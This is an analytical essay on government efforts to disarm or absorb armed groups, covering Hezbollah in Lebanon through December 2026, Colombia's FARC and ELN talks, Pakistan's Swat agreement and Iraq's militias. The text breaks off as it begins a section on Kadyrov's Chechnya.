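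Hezbollah lost its main supply route on 8 December 2024, when rebels in Syria overthrew Bashar al-Assad. A month later Lebanon's parliament elected the army commander, Joseph Aoun, as president, ending a vacancy of more than two years. The new prime minister, Nawaf Salam, omitted the usual endorsement of the resistance from his government's programme. Hezbollah and Amal still had ministers, but no longer enough to block decisions.

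On 5 August 2025 the cabinet told the army to draw up a plan for bringing all weapons under state control by the end of the year. Shia ministers walked out of the discussions. In January 2026 the army said it had finished dismantling Hezbollah's military infrastructure south of the Litani. But fighting broke out there again within weeks, and a Hezbollah official later told journalists that the group had sent in weapons and reinforcements after the war began, according to SpaceWar's *The 'pilot zones' and the plan for a Lebanon ceasefire*. The official had a motive to exaggerate the group's reach, but Hezbollah could still fight in an area the army had declared clear.

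The new war started after the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February. Hezbollah fired rockets at northern Israel in retaliation, and Israel responded with heavy bombing. On 2 March the cabinet declared all of Hezbollah's military and security activities illegal, ordered it to hand over its weapons and authorised the army to use force. The group's two ministers objected to the wording but stayed in the government. A member of the ministerial team told L'Orient Today that without the statement, "no one would have even answered our phone calls". That suggests ministers wanted foreign help in stopping the Israeli attack at least as much as they expected the army to carry out the order.

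The army set up checkpoints and arrested 12 Hezbollah members the next day. L'Orient Today called these measures limited and far short of a breakthrough.

### How much land Israel holds

Israel invaded southern Lebanon that month. Evacuation warnings had driven about 1.2 million people from their homes by the time a ceasefire reduced the fighting on 16 April. Israeli troops stayed, and on 19 April Israel published the outline of a "security zone" to which residents could not return.

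Estimates of the buffer zone's size vary, partly because they measure different things. L'Orient Today's *What we know, in maps, about the 'buffer zone' Israel is claiming* (2026) put the whole zone at about 5.8% of Lebanon and found that Israeli troops occupied 47 of the zone's 62 towns and villages. Kataeb's *Israel’s Southern Lebanon Expansion*, on the website of a Christian party opposed to Hezbollah, gives a much lower figure that it attributes to the Israeli army. For comparison, LBCI's *Israel expands occupied areas in south Lebanon* describes the small area that Israel kept in early 2025. Asharq Al-Awsat's *700 Square Kilometers Under Israeli Occupation in Lebanon* (2026) cites the highest estimate, from Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz.

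| Date | Square kilometres | What the figure covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 10 | Positions kept after the February withdrawal | LBCI |
| 2026, after the invasion | 400 | Zone of 55 villages, according to the Israeli army | Kataeb |
| April 2026 | 602 | Zone of 62 towns and villages that Israel announced | L'Orient Today |
| June 2026 | 608 | Land held, according to experts at the Carnegie Middle East Center | Naharnet |
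| October 2026 | 700 | Katz's figure for the area under Israeli control | Asharq Al-Awsat |

The best estimate of the area of Israel's security zone in south Lebanon in spring and early summer is about 600 square kilometres, since two separate counts agree on it. The zone probably grew after that. Homsi visited villages for *Tracing Israeli army's gradual expansion beyond self-established 'security zone' in south Lebanon* (2026) and found that troops had crossed Israel's own line into at least three communities. But the rise from 608 to 700 square kilometres may overstate the change, because Israel holds some places with permanent garrisons and controls others only through patrols and firepower.

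### The June framework and the pilot zones

On 26 June 2026 Israel, Lebanon and the United States signed a framework agreement in Washington. Lebanon promised to disarm all non-state groups. Israel declared that it had no territorial ambitions in Lebanon and would withdraw in stages as outsiders verified the disarmament. The process starts in small "pilot zones". Once inspectors confirm that an area is free of armed groups, the Lebanese army takes control, civilians return and foreign-funded reconstruction begins. New American aid to the army also depends on verified progress.

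*The Israel-Lebanon Framework Agreement*, a legal analysis from Just Security (2026), contrasts these small steps with Resolution 1701, under which Israel withdrew fully in return for security guarantees that proved inadequate. Small steps are easier to agree on when neither side trusts the other, because a betrayal in one village does less harm than one across the whole south. Human rights groups criticised the agreement for making displaced families wait for a disarmament they cannot carry out themselves.

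Hezbollah was not part of the negotiations and rejected the agreement. Its leader, Naim Qassem, demanded that Israel leave unconditionally, while Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Israel would not leave until Hezbollah gave up its weapons (Al-Monitor, *Lebanon, Israel and US sign trilateral framework pact*, 2026). A disarmed Hezbollah could not force Israel to complete the withdrawal, and Israel would lose its main means of pressing for disarmament if it left first. Hassan Fadlallah, a Hezbollah member of parliament, said the government could not carry out the agreement without civil war (Dockery and Sasipornkarn, *US, Lebanon, Israel sign framework agreement*, 2026).

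The Lebanese army began moving into the first pilot village, Zawtar al-Gharbiya, on 21 July, and a few families went home. The two governments had still not settled who would inspect cleared areas (Eichner, 2026, *IDF begins pullback as Lebanese army enters pilot zones*). Israel also kept commanding positions outside the village from which it could still strike, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Retains Operational Control After Withdrawing from Zawtar al-Gharbiyeh* (2026). On 26 July the Lebanese army accused Israel of preventing Lebanese soldiers from taking over villages as agreed.

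The occupation has put pressure on the Lebanese government to disarm Hezbollah, but it has also restored the group's oldest argument for staying armed. After 2000, Hezbollah had to justify its arsenal by pointing to the Shebaa Farms, but it can now point to dozens of occupied villages, most of them Shia.

### The explosives case of December 2026

In October 2026 the authorities stopped a truck at Dahr al-Baidar, on the road from eastern Lebanon to Beirut, and found half a ton of explosives. Hezbollah publicly admitted that the explosives were its own, which it rarely does. Ya Libnan's *Hezbollah protests in Beirut against referral of explosives case to Judicial Council* (2026) reports that Hezbollah said it had meant to use them against Israeli troops in the south. The group had moved weapons freely through parts of Lebanon for decades.

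On 1 December the cabinet referred the case against 13 people to the Judicial Council, a special court for crimes against state security whose verdicts cannot be appealed. Hezbollah's two ministers walked out. The group called its supporters into the streets against the government for the first time since the disarmament decision, according to Naharnet's *Hezbollah supporters rally, block roads as cabinet refers explosives case* (2026). Protesters blocked roads in Beirut with burning tyres, and security forces responded with tear gas and shots in the air.

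By 4 December, security agencies had detained 17 people whom they accused of offences including throwing hand grenades. *Hezbollah warns of ‘surprises’ as clashes with Lebanese army continue* (Houssari, 2026) quotes Wafiq Safa, a senior Hezbollah official, as saying the group "cannot be defeated or ended". On 5 December, Qassem announced a campaign of protests and other civil action, according to *Hezbollah chief vows more protests against Lebanese government* (Bassam, Abouhassira and Alashray, 2026).

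In this dispute, as in May 2008, the cabinet used its legal powers against part of Hezbollah's military system. In 2008 the group's fighters took west Beirut within three days of the decision, and the cabinet gave way within nine days. Four days after the referral, Hezbollah had not tried to seize the capital and Salam's government had not backed down. Amal kept its supporters out of the first protest, which left Hezbollah more isolated than in 2008. Hezbollah may have been too weak to repeat its 2008 attack, or it may have been saving that option for later, and the outcome could still change. Homsi (2026), in *Why are Hezbollah supporters protesting in Lebanon and what is at stake?*, describes the referral as a threat to Hezbollah's efforts to rebuild its arsenal, so the group has much more at stake than the fate of 13 defendants.

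### Why the government stopped endorsing Hezbollah's weapons

Israel's 2024 campaign was probably the most important cause of the exemption's end. Syria's withdrawal in 2005 and a hostile cabinet in 2008 had not ended it, because Hezbollah was still strong enough to make disarmament too dangerous. The 2006 war had not ended it either, because Hezbollah's leadership survived and the group could quickly rearm through Syria. In 2024 Hezbollah lost most of its senior commanders, and then the route through Syria as well.

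The loss of patrons is only part of the explanation, because Iran has not abandoned Hezbollah. Iran made Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon a condition for ending its war with the United States. But Iran's support has also become a burden for Hezbollah. In March 2026, Hezbollah brought Lebanon into a war over Iran, and many of the Shia families displaced by Israel's evacuation orders were openly angry about it.

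The new cabinet based its policy on Hezbollah's weakness, but it had also come to power largely because of that weakness. No election explains the change, since the parliament that elected Aoun and accepted Salam had been in place since the 2022 vote. Hezbollah had also failed to keep the most valuable part of its side of the arrangement, which was to deter Israel. A government might tolerate a private army that did so, but this one had brought on two devastating Israeli campaigns within three years.

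The state has so far ended only its official endorsement of Hezbollah's weapons. In practice, it still leaves most of the organisation alone. It arrests some members and seizes some shipments, which is closer to containment than to an attempt to destroy the group.

### Why the army still avoids a confrontation

About 30% of Lebanon's soldiers are Shia, and the army's commander, Rodolph Haykal, fears that some would desert if he ordered them to fight Hezbollah. He warned the cabinet of a possible confrontation on the day of the ban. The cabinet's order was categorical, but a minister told L'Orient Today that Haykal obtained approval to carry it out as he saw fit.

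The army is also poor. It has 80,000 soldiers and receives $150–200 million a year in foreign aid, according to L'Orient-Le Jour's *L’armée libanaise peut-elle réellement désarmer le Hezbollah ?* (2026). That is about $1,900 to $2,500 a year per soldier, which is probably too little to cover their pay of $200 to $250 a month. Their pay is worth a quarter of what it was before Lebanon's economy collapsed in 2019. Soldiers on these wages have little reason to risk their lives in a fight that might divide their own towns.

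The fear of civil war is reasonable, but Hezbollah also uses it as a threat and the army uses it as an excuse. The army did not split in 2007 when it fought a three-month battle against Fatah al-Islam, a jihadist group in a Palestinian refugee camp, though that group had almost no Lebanese following. The arrests and seizures of 2026 are a more relevant test, and they have not caused mass desertions. However, they have been too small to show much about what soldiers would do if Haykal sent them to storm Hezbollah's main depots.

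Haykal also objects that Israeli attacks obstruct the disarmament plan. Soldiers who raided Shia towns under Israeli bombardment could easily appear to be helping Israel. In March the army was considering the less dangerous option of taking over weapons depots in Beirut's evacuated southern suburbs under international supervision, but neither Hezbollah nor Israel had agreed to it.

Hezbollah also has reasons beyond the loss of power to fear disarmament. Walter found that rebels were much more likely to settle when an outside power guaranteed their safety. The June framework assigns verification of disarmament to the United States, which is Israel's closest ally and went to war with Iran, Hezbollah's patron. The framework offers no guarantee to fighters who disarm. Iran could not easily provide one either, since Israel and the United States would reject it.

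The Israeli army has said it will disarm Hezbollah itself if the Lebanese government does not, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel, Hezbollah Brace for Prolonged Fighting in South Lebanon*. Haykal therefore has to weigh the risk of civil war if he acts against the likelihood of a longer occupation or another Israeli offensive if he doesn't.

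## Case histories of territory ceded during peace talks

Colombia took a much larger risk in November 1998 than Lebanon has with its pilot zones, which cover only a few villages at a time. It withdrew its soldiers and police from five southern municipalities to hold peace talks there with the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a Marxist guerrilla army that taxed the cocaine trade. The zone, known as El Caguán, covered about 42,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Switzerland, although Indepaz's *El Caguán* (2013) gives 47,000. The talks failed, and the government ended the zone in February 2002. The army used those three years to rebuild itself, though many Colombians remember the zone as a gift to the guerrillas.

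### Why Colombia withdrew from El Caguán

The FARC had been overrunning military bases since 1996, and in March 1998 it destroyed much of an elite army battalion at El Billar. That year, in a leaked assessment, US intelligence warned that the FARC could defeat the government within five years. In *Let the Rebels Rule?*, a master's thesis on the zone, Pérez-Cardona adds that every earlier attempt to demobilise the group had failed and that the public broadly favoured negotiation.

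Andrés Pastrana won Colombia's presidency in June 1998 after promising peace. Before he took office, he met the FARC's leader, Manuel Marulanda, who would not negotiate until the army left an area where the FARC had been strong since the 1960s. Pastrana agreed. The zone covered less than 4% of the country's territory, and because the FARC already had power there, the government gave up less control than a map would suggest. But about 87,500 civilians lived in the zone, and nobody asked them whether they wanted the FARC to govern them.

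### Rules without inspectors

Pastrana's order of October 1998 created the zone for three months, and he kept extending it. The order set no limit on the weapons the FARC could bring in. There was no ceasefire in the rest of the country, so the two sides kept fighting there while they negotiated in the zone.

A civic police force under the mayors was supposed to keep order. According to Pérez-Cardona, the FARC chose half of the force's members and had the final say over it. In the first year the FARC also expelled the public prosecutor and told the parish priest of San Vicente, the main town, to leave, which removed two of the people best placed to report abuses.

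PA-X, a database of peace agreements, includes the *Comunicado del Presidente Andres Pastrana y Manuel Marulanda de las FARC*, a joint statement that the two leaders signed on 2 May 1999. The government took it to mean that an international commission would check what happened in the zone. The FARC refused inspectors, and the talks stalled for months. They resumed in October after the government dropped the demand.

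Officials later wrote much stricter rules for a smaller zone meant for another guerrilla group, the National Liberation Army (ELN). PA-X lists provisions on the zone's limits, its duration, how to end it, and how the civil police would recruit and arm themselves. Local protesters and right-wing paramilitaries blocked the zone, so nobody found out whether these rules would have worked.

Each expiry date gave Pastrana a chance to demand better behaviour, but he had staked his presidency on the talks and the FARC knew it. In November 2000 the FARC froze the talks, complaining that the government was doing too little about the paramilitaries. The complaint had substance, since paramilitaries were committing most of the country's massacres, sometimes with soldiers' help. When the two leaders agreed to resume in February 2001, Pastrana also promised to extend the zone, according to the Los Angeles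 Times' *Colombia Reaches Pact to Resume Peace Talks*, so the FARC gained more time by returning to talks it had suspended.

### How the FARC used the zone

Most accusations about the zone came from people with a motive to exaggerate. The army had opposed the withdrawal, and the defence minister resigned over it in May 1999. American officials had to persuade Congress to pay for Colombia's war. Colombia Reports notes that the Colombian and American governments accused the FARC of trafficking arms and drugs there, while the scholar James Brittain stressed the essential services the group provided to residents. Both accounts can be true, and other sources support some of the accusations.

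| Alleged use | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Holding hostages | Court rulings, freed captives, and former commanders' admissions of hostage-taking in 2021 | Strong |
| Recruitment | Human Rights Watch's reports of child fighters | Strong that it happened, weak on numbers |
| Coca | Farmers grew it there before 1998, and the FARC taxed it | Strong, but the zone may have changed little |
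| Training by foreigners | The visit of three Irishmen with links to the IRA | Disputed |
| Airstrips | Aerial photographs that Pastrana showed on television | Strong that they existed, weak on what the planes carried |

The hostage-taking is the best documented. According to Colombia Reports, Colombia's highest administrative court held the state liable for crimes in the zone after victims sued the government for abandoning them. The judges had no reason to help the army's case, since they were ordering the government to pay.

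The evidence on foreign training is weaker. Police arrested the three Irishmen in August 2001 as they left Colombia after visiting the zone. A judge acquitted them of training the FARC, but an appeal court later convicted them.

In its largest known arms deal, the FARC received about 10,000 rifles by parachute in 1999. They were dropped in the eastern jungle, well outside El Caguán, so the group did not need the zone to get them. A Peruvian court later convicted Peru's former intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, of arranging the shipment.

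The zone also gave FARC commanders a safe place to meet and compare how they governed in different parts of the country. Pérez-Cardona reports that the FARC built about 140 kilometres of roads, opened offices to hear residents' complaints, and in 2000 wrote formal rules on taxation and corruption. The tax rule applied to anyone in Colombia with assets above $1 million, and the FARC threatened to kidnap those who didn't pay.

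On 20 February 2002 FARC members hijacked an airliner and kidnapped a senator on board. Pastrana ended the talks that night and ordered the immediate bombing of the zone, according to Amnesty International's *San Vicente del Caguán tras la ruptura de las conversaciones de paz* (2002). The army regained the town centres, but the FARC stayed in the countryside until 2016. Soldiers often treated residents as collaborators and restricted their trade in food and fuel.

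### Violence on either side of the border

Pérez-Cardona used a 2014 agricultural census to compare rural households just inside the zone's border with those just outside it. The government had drawn the zone along existing municipal boundaries, so families on the two sides should have been similar before 1998. Those inside were about 10 percentage points less likely to report forced displacement, a reduction of nearly 60% relative to the average. They also had 0.4 more years of schooling. This is probably because the FARC had no armed rival in the zone and therefore less reason to fight over it.

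The result is plausible but uncertain. Pérez-Cardona repeated the analysis with false borders, where there should have been no effect, and still found one for some outcomes. The census also missed anyone who had fled and never returned. And if FARC units used the zone as a base for attacks on neighbouring districts, they would have made life outside worse, so the zone would look peaceful by comparison even if life inside had not improved. Across Colombia, kidnappings reached a record of more than 3,500 in 2000, though the FARC was responsible for only some of them.

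Later talks with the FARC, which began in 2012, took place in Cuba and did not require the government to withdraw from any territory. *The Aftermath of Peace* (Albarrán, Robles and Sanz-de-Galdeano, 2025) compares municipalities with more and less FARC presence before and after the ceasefire that the group declared on its own in December 2014. It finds a substantial and lasting fall in severe episodes of displacement where the group had been present. The FARC could therefore reduce violence without first receiving territory.

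### What the army did in the same years

Pastrana's government increased the number of professional soldiers from about 22,000 in 1998 to about 55,000 in 2002. They were volunteers who, unlike most conscripts, could fight far from their bases. The government also created a rapid-deployment force and improved cooperation between the army and the air force. In July 2000 the United States approved $1.3 billion for Plan Colombia, an anti-drug programme. About $860 million of this was for Colombia itself, mostly for the army and police, and paid for helicopters that could carry troops quickly to a town under attack. American law at first restricted the aid to fighting drugs, but in 2002 Congress let Colombia use it against the guerrillas too.

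The FARC also grew, to about 20,000 fighters by 2002 according to official estimates. Its size in 1998 is uncertain, but if it had about 15,000 fighters then, Colombia went from having three professional soldiers for every two guerrillas to almost three for every one. Over the next decade the army killed several of the FARC's top leaders, and the group lost more than half its fighters. In 2010 the air force killed the FARC's military chief, Jorge Briceño, in the former zone.

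So the state gained more from these years than the FARC did, but it is less clear that the zone itself helped the state. The army kept fighting in the other 96% of the country throughout the talks, and might have expanded just as fast without them. The zone's main benefit to the government was probably political. Three years of failed negotiations convinced many voters that the FARC did not want peace, and in May 2002 they elected Álvaro Uribe, who had promised to fight it. The people who lived in the zone or were held hostage there suffered much of the harm.

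### The Swat agreement of 2009

Pakistan ceded authority over the Swat valley for only about ten weeks. By early 2009 the local Taliban, under Maulana Fazlullah, controlled most of the valley despite more than a year of army operations. In February the provincial government agreed to introduce Islamic courts in Swat and the surrounding region. In return, Fazlullah's father-in-law, the cleric Sufi Muhammad, was to persuade the fighters to disarm.

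Sufi Muhammad did not command the Taliban fighters, and the agreement did not provide for independent monitors. The fighters kept their weapons. In April, soon after the president signed the new court system into law, the Taliban took over Buner, a neighbouring district about 100 kilometres from Islamabad. The army attacked at the end of the month and retook Swat's main town by the end of May. About two million people fled the fighting in the region. Fazlullah escaped and later led the Pakistani Taliban.

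The Taliban lost the valley partly because they expanded so quickly. Many Pakistanis had opposed a war against fellow Muslims, but the share with an unfavourable view of the Taliban rose from 33% in 2008 to 70% in 2009, according to the Pew Research Center. The advance on Buner was probably one cause, and a widely seen video of Taliban men flogging a young woman also turned people against them. The agreement helped the government by letting the public see how the Taliban behaved after getting what they asked for.

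### Colombia's "total peace"

Gustavo Petro became president of Colombia in August 2022 and tried to negotiate with nearly all of the country's armed groups at once. On New Year's Eve he announced ceasefires with five of them, but the ELN said it had not agreed to one. A ceasefire with the ELN began in August 2023, with monitors from the United Nations and the Catholic Church, and lasted a year. In January 2025 the ELN attacked a rival group in the Catatumbo region, killing dozens of people and driving more than 50,000 from their homes. Petro then suspended the talks.

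*Colombia's de la Espriella ends negotiations with armed groups* (Dorado Suaza, 2026) reports that membership of armed groups grew from 13,000 in 2022 to 27,000 in 2025. Such counts usually include unarmed helpers. The groups were already growing before Petro took office, so his policy doesn't explain the whole increase. But the ceasefires mainly restrained fighting between the groups and the army, which left the groups free to recruit and to fight each other for territory with less fear of a military offensive. The army did not use the time as it had under Pastrana, and it had to ground many of its Russian-made helicopters because it could not get them serviced.

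The Fundación Ideas para la Paz, a Colombian research institute, concluded that violence had not fallen and that fighters who wanted to leave had no clear legal route to civilian life (quoted in Carvajal 2026, *Se cerraron todas las mesas de diálogos de paz en el paìs*). Carvajal also notes that one splinter group handed over 585 explosive devices for destruction.

The clearest success was a small assembly zone in Valle del Guamuez, in the southern department of Putumayo. The government created it in February 2026, and 99 members of the Comandos de la Frontera, a group with roots in the FARC, gave up their weapons there in June. Semana's *¿Qué pasará con los 99 disidentes de las Farc* (2026) called this the only tangible achievement of total peace. The zone housed people who had disarmed, unlike El Caguán, which had sheltered an army that kept its weapons.

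Petro's successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office in August 2026 after promising to end the policy. By 29 August he had signed resolutions closing three sets of talks, on the grounds that the groups had broken agreements or shown no real will to make peace, according to Europa Press' *De la Espriella pone fin oficialmente a los procesos de diálogo* (2026). By 11 September he had closed all the others. Las Dos Orillas' *De la Espriella entierra de un plumazo cualquier diálogo* (2026) reported that fighters were scattering to avoid the bombing the government had announced.

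De la Espriella also ordered the Putumayo zone to close on 30 September, although the people in it had already disarmed. Some left at once. Mejía Serrano (2026), in *No sabemos para dónde cogieron* ("We don't know where they went"), and the government's former negotiator both warned that those who left might take up arms again. The 62 who stayed went to court. A judge suspended the closure and ordered the state to provide them with food, health care and security (Carvajal, 2026, *La ZUT para desmovilizados sigue abierta en el Putumayo*).

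The government gave the former fighters 48 hours to leave anyway, El Espectador's *Gobierno dio 48 horas para cierre de Zona de Ubicación Temporal (ZUT)* (2026) reported. The national ombudsman asked the courts to intervene urgently, according to Semana's *Gobierno ordena cierre de zona donde permanecen desmovilizados en Putumayo* (2026). On 3 October, Pulzo's *Gobierno extiende plazo para salida de excombatientes de los Comandos de Frontera* (2026) reported that the government had extended the deadline but that the former fighters' future was still uncertain.

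The 99 had kept their side of the deal but, as Walter's work on civil wars would predict, could not make a new president keep the state's. Any Colombian group that receives a similar offer has good reason to keep its guns until someone other than the president can guarantee the terms.

### What decides who gains

| Arrangement | Who checked | Limits on the group | What the state built up | Who gained more |
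|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Caguán, 1998–2002 | Nobody independent | None on weapons | A larger professional army with US helicopters | The state |
| Swat, 2009 | Nobody independent | A promise to disarm, which the Taliban broke | Little, but the army was already much stronger | The state |
| ELN ceasefire, 2023–2024 | The UN and the Catholic Church | Few on growth | Little | Probably the ELN |
| Putumayo zone, 2026 | A monitoring mechanism | Members gave up their weapons | Not relevant to 99 people | The state |

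Verification helps only if monitors check what changes the balance of power. Monitors of the ELN ceasefire could report clashes with the army, but counting the group's new recruits would have shown more about who was gaining from the ceasefire. Inspectors in El Caguán could have looked for hostages and airstrips, and their reports would have been more credible than the army's.

Limits on growth inside a zone also do little if the group can grow elsewhere. Pérez-Cardona puts the number of FARC members in El Caguán at about 4,000, or roughly a fifth of the group's strength in 2002. A strict cap there would have left the other four-fifths free to expand. Limits work better when the whole group has to assemble in one place, as the Comandos de la Frontera members did on a very small scale.

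How fast each side rearmed seems to have mattered most, as the shifting-power model predicts. Colombia came out ahead after 2002 with no inspectors and no limits, because its army improved faster than the FARC did. It probably fell behind under Petro, even with monitors, because the armed groups grew while the army did not. These are only a few cases, and a government cannot always tell in advance which side will grow faster. For example, when Pastrana withdrew his soldiers from El Caguán, American funding for Plan Colombia was still 20 months away.

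## Case histories of armed groups paid or absorbed by the state

A government that cedes territory to an armed group usually leaves the group to find its own income. It can also pay the group directly, and the benefit to the government depends largely on who commands the fighters afterwards.

If the government pays a group just to stay quiet, the group keeps its weapons, its commanders and any other income. It can go back to war as soon as the payments stop, and it can threaten to do so whenever it wants more money. If the government puts the group on its payroll as a unit, the fighters have salaries and perhaps pensions to lose. But they still take orders from their old commander, who often hands out their pay and can take the whole unit back to war. If the government dissolves the group, the army posts its fighters to mixed units under officers it chooses, so a former commander who wanted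 to fight again would first have to get his men back. Dissolution is therefore the safest form of absorption for the state, but groups fear it for the same reason that the rebels Walter describes feared disarmament.

### The Sons of Iraq

In September 2006 Sunni tribal leaders in Iraq's Anbar province turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq, which had been killing their relatives and taking over their smuggling routes. American officers supported them and copied the arrangement elsewhere in 2007. The recruits, many of them former insurgents, became known as the Sons of Iraq. They guarded checkpoints near their homes, under local leaders and with their own rifles, and most earned about $300 a month. At its peak in 2008 the programme had about 100,000 members, so its payroll was roughly $30 million a month, at a time when the United States was spending more than $10 billion a month on the war.

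Iraq Body Count, which tallies reported civilian deaths, recorded about 29,500 in 2006 and 10,300 in 2008. The United States had also sent some 30,000 extra troops in 2007, and the Shia cleric Moqtada al-Sadr had ordered his militia to stop fighting. Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro tried to separate these causes in *Testing the Surge* (2012) by comparing the trend in violence before and after the Sons of Iraq formed in each of 38 areas. Violence fell faster afterwards in 24 of them. They concluded that neither the extra troops nor the Sons of Iraq would have been enough alone. Tribes may have been more willing to change sides where al-Qaeda was already losing, so the comparison could overstate the effect of the payments.

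Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki's government took over the payroll of the Sons of Iraq between October 2008 and the spring of 2009. It promised to put 20% of the men in the security forces and find civilian government jobs for the rest. By July 2010 it had offered jobs to 41,000 of the 94,000 members, according to Pentagon figures that The New York Times reported. Only about 9,000 of these jobs were in the security forces, enough for about 10% of the members, and much of the other work was temporary or menial. Wages often arrived months late. The police arrested some of the group's leaders, and al-Qaeda murdered others.

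The Sons of Iraq could do little about this because they were hundreds of local units with no common command, and could not threaten Maliki with a united return to war. The Americans who had made the original deal left in December 2011. Some of the Sons of Iraq rejoined the insurgency, though nobody knows how many. When al-Qaeda's successor, Islamic State, captured Fallujah and Mosul in 2014, some of the tribes fought against it and others stayed out or joined. The broken promise was only one cause of these defeats, since Islamic State had also gained a base in Syria's civil war, but it deprived the government of allies who knew the insurgents personally.

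### How Iraq's militias joined the payroll

The army's collapse at Mosul in June 2014 led Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, Iraq's most senior Shia cleric, to call for volunteers. Most of them joined Shia militias, several of which Iran had been arming for years. The government grouped the militias under an umbrella body, the Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF), and a 2016 law made the PMF part of the armed services under the prime minister's direct supervision. But Taqi (2026), in *Who Holds the Keys to Iraq’s Popular Mobilization Forces?*, writes that its brigades still belong to separate factions with their own loyalties and ties to Iran. The factions also won seats in parliament, which gave them a say in decisions about their own weapons, as cabinet posts did for Hezbollah.

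The PMF's registered membership almost doubled from about 122,000 in 2021 to 238,000 in the 2023 budget, which gave it 3.5 trillion dinars. قادر (2026) reported in *پشکی حەشدی شەعبی لە بودجەی 2027 نزیکەی 40% زیاد کراوە*, for the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw, that the draft budget for 2027 raises this by 40% to 4.9 trillion dinars (about $3.8 billion at 1,300 dinars to the dollar). Salaries account for 4.5 trillion of that. A member of the parliamentary finance committee thought the increase probably reflected retirements, replacements for the retirees, and a share of 50,000 new military contracts.

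The money helped Iraq recover its territory from Islamic State, but it did not give the government control over whom the factions fought. Several factions have claimed attacks on American forces in Gulf states since the war on Iran began in February 2026. They include Kataib Hezbollah, which is Iran's most powerful ally among the factions and is separate from Lebanon's Hezbollah. In September, attackers struck Saudi oil facilities from southern Iraq while the ruling coalition was negotiating over the factions' weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Arsenal of Iraqi Armed Factions ‘Remaining Until 2028’* (2026).

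Faction leaders may also control whether their men get paid. Hussein (2026), in *Iran’s Financial Woes Hit Iraqi Militia Paychecks*, reported that most fighters in three Iran-aligned militias had received no salary for at least two months, amid reports that their leaders were diverting the money to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The article's five sources were all fighters or fighters' relatives. If they are right, a commander could control his men by withholding their wages, and a state could prevent this by paying each fighter directly.

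### The deadline of 30 September 2026

Prime Minister Ali al-Zaidi, who took office in 2026, gave the factions until the end of September to surrender their weapons. His government tied the date to the departure of the US-led coalition, according to *Iraq links militia disarmament to September deadline for US-led coalition withdrawal* (Mahmoud, 2026). Linking the two weakened the factions' argument that they needed weapons to resist an occupation.

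Some groups pledged early to cooperate. Sadr announced on 27 May that his armed wing, Saraya al-Salam, would merge with the state, and on 4 June the group handed security in Samarra to the army (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sadr Hands over Saraya al-Salam to Iraqi Govt* (2026)). Asaib Ahl al-Haq, a hard-line faction close to Iran, and the smaller Kataib al-Imam also promised to put their weapons under state control (Arab News' *What do Iraq’s latest militia disarmament pledges really mean for state authority?* (2026)). In August the ruling coalition threatened to use the counter-terrorism law against any armed activity after the deadline (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iraq’s Ruling Coalition Warns Factions to Lay Down Weapons* (2026)).

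On 15 August a government spokesman said the demand did not apply to the PMF, which was already part of the armed forces, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iraq says arms of mobilization forces will not be collected*. Taqi's sources then described an agreement, based on a proposal by the speaker of Iran's parliament, under which factions would hand their weapons only to the commission that runs the PMF. A faction with brigades in the PMF could therefore comply by giving its missiles to an organisation it had helped to build.

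Zaidi's government missed the deadline. On 22 September Saadoon (2026), in *Iraqi Government Reaches Agreement With Factions on Weapons*, cited four government sources who described a new two-stage plan. From 1 October to 1 January the factions would stop issuing statements and using Iraqi territory for military activity. By the end of June 2027 they would gradually hand over ballistic missiles, rockets and attack drones, and brigades still outside the PMF would join it. Zaidi described a stricter plan to The New York Times. According to Ynet's *Iraq PM gives Iran-backed militias until June 2027 to disarm and disband* (2026), he said state forces would absorb fighters individually after a 90-day truce, and any group still armed after the new deadline would become an outlaw.

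Taking in fighters one by one would dissolve the groups, while moving whole brigades into the PMF would put more of the groups on the payroll with their commanders still in charge. *‘It’s still an American occupation’* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that the most hardline factions rejected disarmament anyway and wanted more time and large concessions. On the day of the original deadline, *Fears raised by critics as Iraqi government approves controversial PMF law* (Aldroubi, 2026) reported that the cabinet had approved a bill that could make the PMF a permanent institution. The next day Zaidi formally moved the deadline to 30 June 2027 and called 1 October "a serious beginning" (*Iraqi PM sets June 30 deadline for pro-Iran factions to disarm*, Naharnet, 2026).

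### The standoff at Jurf al-Sakhar

The first real test came in November at Jurf al-Sakhar, an area south of Baghdad where Kataib Hezbollah had kept an armed presence for more than a decade. Investigators accused the group of smuggling state oil from the area. One member of parliament said thermal images showed 25 tanker trucks carrying 36,000 litres each, according to ABC News' *Iran-backed group warns Iraqi forces against entering its stronghold near Baghdad* (2026). The group said it refined fuel only for its own vehicles and generators. Zaidi dismissed nine officials and announced on 16 November that troops would enter the area that week. The head of the Revolutionary Guard's foreign wing arrived in Baghdad the same day to help mediate, according to two Kataib Hezbollah officials. The next day, Kataib Hezbollah threatened to fight any government forces that entered.

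Government forces entered the stronghold on 20 November without a fight. Nazeh, Hameed and Abouhassira reported in *Iraqi security forces deploy in Iran-backed militia stronghold* (2026) that the deal would send the group's members to other parts of Iraq. Naharnet reported in *Iraqi government and militia reach compromise on group's stronghold* (2026) that PMF brigades, including some Kataib Hezbollah fighters, would help garrison the area. Both reports can be true if some members left and others stayed as government troops.

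The government gained an oil pipeline, which its Energy Police now guard. It also plans to reopen the roads and bring back displaced families. Kataib Hezbollah lost exclusive control of its main base but kept its weapons. Zaidi said he wanted to contain the factions rather than exclude them (Goldberg (2026), in *Iraq reclaims positions from Iran-backed Kataib Hezbollah militia*). On 4 December he again called for all weapons to go to the state, and tens of thousands of Sadr's supporters rallied in Baghdad to back him (Rasheed, Nazeh and Abouhassira (2026), in *Reformist Iraqi leader calls for disarmament, gains backing of key cleric*). Sadr has long competed with the Iran-aligned factions, so he would gain from their disarmament.

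### Kadyrov's Chechnya

Russia paid former Chechen rebels salaries and let them run Chechnya's government. Akhmad Kadyrov, a Muslim cleric who had supported the separatists in their first war with Russia, changed sides in 1999, after the 1996 settlement broke down. President Vladimir Putin put him in charge of Chechnya in 2000, and rebels killed him with a bomb in 2004. His son Ramzan, who had commanded his bodyguards, became prime minister in 2006 and president in 2007, soon after turning 30, the minimum age for the presidency.

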